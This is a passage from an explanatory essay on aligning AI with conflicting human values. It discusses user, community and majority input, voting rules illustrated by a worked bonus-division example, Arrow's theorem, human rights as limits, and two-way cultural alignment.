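The case for letting the user decide is strongest when nobody else bears the consequences. If Ana wants help dividing her own savings fairly among charities, her concept of fairness is the relevant one, and she is best placed to notice when the assistant gets it wrong. The case weakens when others are affected. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post, describes a household robot that serves a mother, a father, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Their interests conflict, and the robot's buyer is only one of them.

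Affected communities have a claim because they live with the results and usually know better than outsiders what a word such as "honour" means locally. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone an AI affects, including small children, who would need someone to represent them. Where asking everybody is impractical, they suggest choosing a representative panel, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, whereas developers have mostly recruited through sites for paid online work. They also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree strongly. But a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate AIs with different goals could come into conflict. A community also has to settle who speaks for it, which matters to the woman whose relatives object to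 her job.

People who dislike the result of a fair procedure may still accept it. Gabriel suggests imagining what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either Ana or Ben would probably reject an AI that understood only the more common concept of fairness. Gabriel also considers actual votes, which can give a decision legitimacy because people have endorsed it.

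The winner of a vote can depend on the rule used to combine the votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three ways to divide a bonus.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | equal shares | by hours | by need |
| 4 | equal shares | by need | by hours |
| 9 | by hours | by need | equal shares |
| 4 | by need | equal shares | by hours |
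| 2 | by need | by hours | equal shares |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Division by need wins with 25 points, ahead of hours with 24 and equal shares with 20. Instant runoff removes need, which has the fewest first places, and passes its six votes to those voters' next choices. Equal shares then beats hours by 12 to 11. The third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer equal shares to hours (12 to 11), hours to need (13 to 10) and need to equal shares (15 to 8). Because these results form a cycle, the method drops the narrowest one, equal shares over hours, and hours wins.

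No rule could remove this flaw altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings satisfies a short list of mild conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. Training on human feedback also combines people's preferences by some rule, whether or not the developer chose it. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard methods amount to a Borda count, whose result can change when someone adds a near-copy of an existing option, and a chatbot's possible answers include many near-copies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that identifies such failures and argues for handling disagreement by explicit principles.

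People who know that their ratings will shape an AI may also exaggerate. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, two people rate a reply 6 out of 10 and a third honestly rates it 3, for an average of 5. The third person can pull the average down to 4 by claiming 0. The median would stay at 6, so exaggerating would have no effect on it, but a sincere and serious objection from that person would have no effect either.

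Differences between people's concepts can undermine a vote. If a ballot asks whether AI should be "fair", Ana and Ben can both vote yes but mean different things by the word. Voting on worked cases, such as the £900 bonus, would expose more of the disagreement.

The remaining proposal is to set limits that no user, community or majority can override. Gabriel considers human rights the leading candidate, because people from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have endorsed them for different reasons, without needing to share a theory of morality. These limits would also address the worry about harmful norms, since popular support for a practice within a society would not be enough to justify an AI taking part in it.

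But rights leave a lot undecided. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance about what an AI should pursue, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, and it is unclear how they apply to an AI. People can disagree about whether a given humiliation counts as degrading treatment, so applying a right can bring back the question of whose concept to use. Rights therefore work best for ruling out the worst outcomes, and they don't settle how to divide Ana and Ben's bonus.

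### Adjustment in both directions

All these proposals assume that human values already exist and that a developer then builds them into a system. Bravansky, Trhlík and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI cultural alignment*, argue that cultural alignment should be a two-way process. In a case study of GPT-4o, they found that its cultural alignment depended on how people structured their interactions with it. They recommend finding out which values matter for a particular system, instead of importing general ones from a survey, and letting users shape their interactions with it.

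This has a clear advantage for concepts, because a survey can't anticipate every case in which people's ideas of fairness diverge, whereas Ana can object when an assistant misapplies the word, and the assistant can ask what she meant. But it favours people who have the time and confidence to object, and it leaves open what should happen when Ben's corrections contradict hers.

AI systems also influence people. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that AI writing suggestions push users' writing towards Western styles. If the same happened to concepts, people and AI systems would agree more closely each year even if developers changed nothing, because people's concepts would be moving closer to the AI's. A researcher who compared only the current answers of people and AI systems would mistake this for successful alignment, so it would be useful to record how people organise concepts before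 they rely on these systems.
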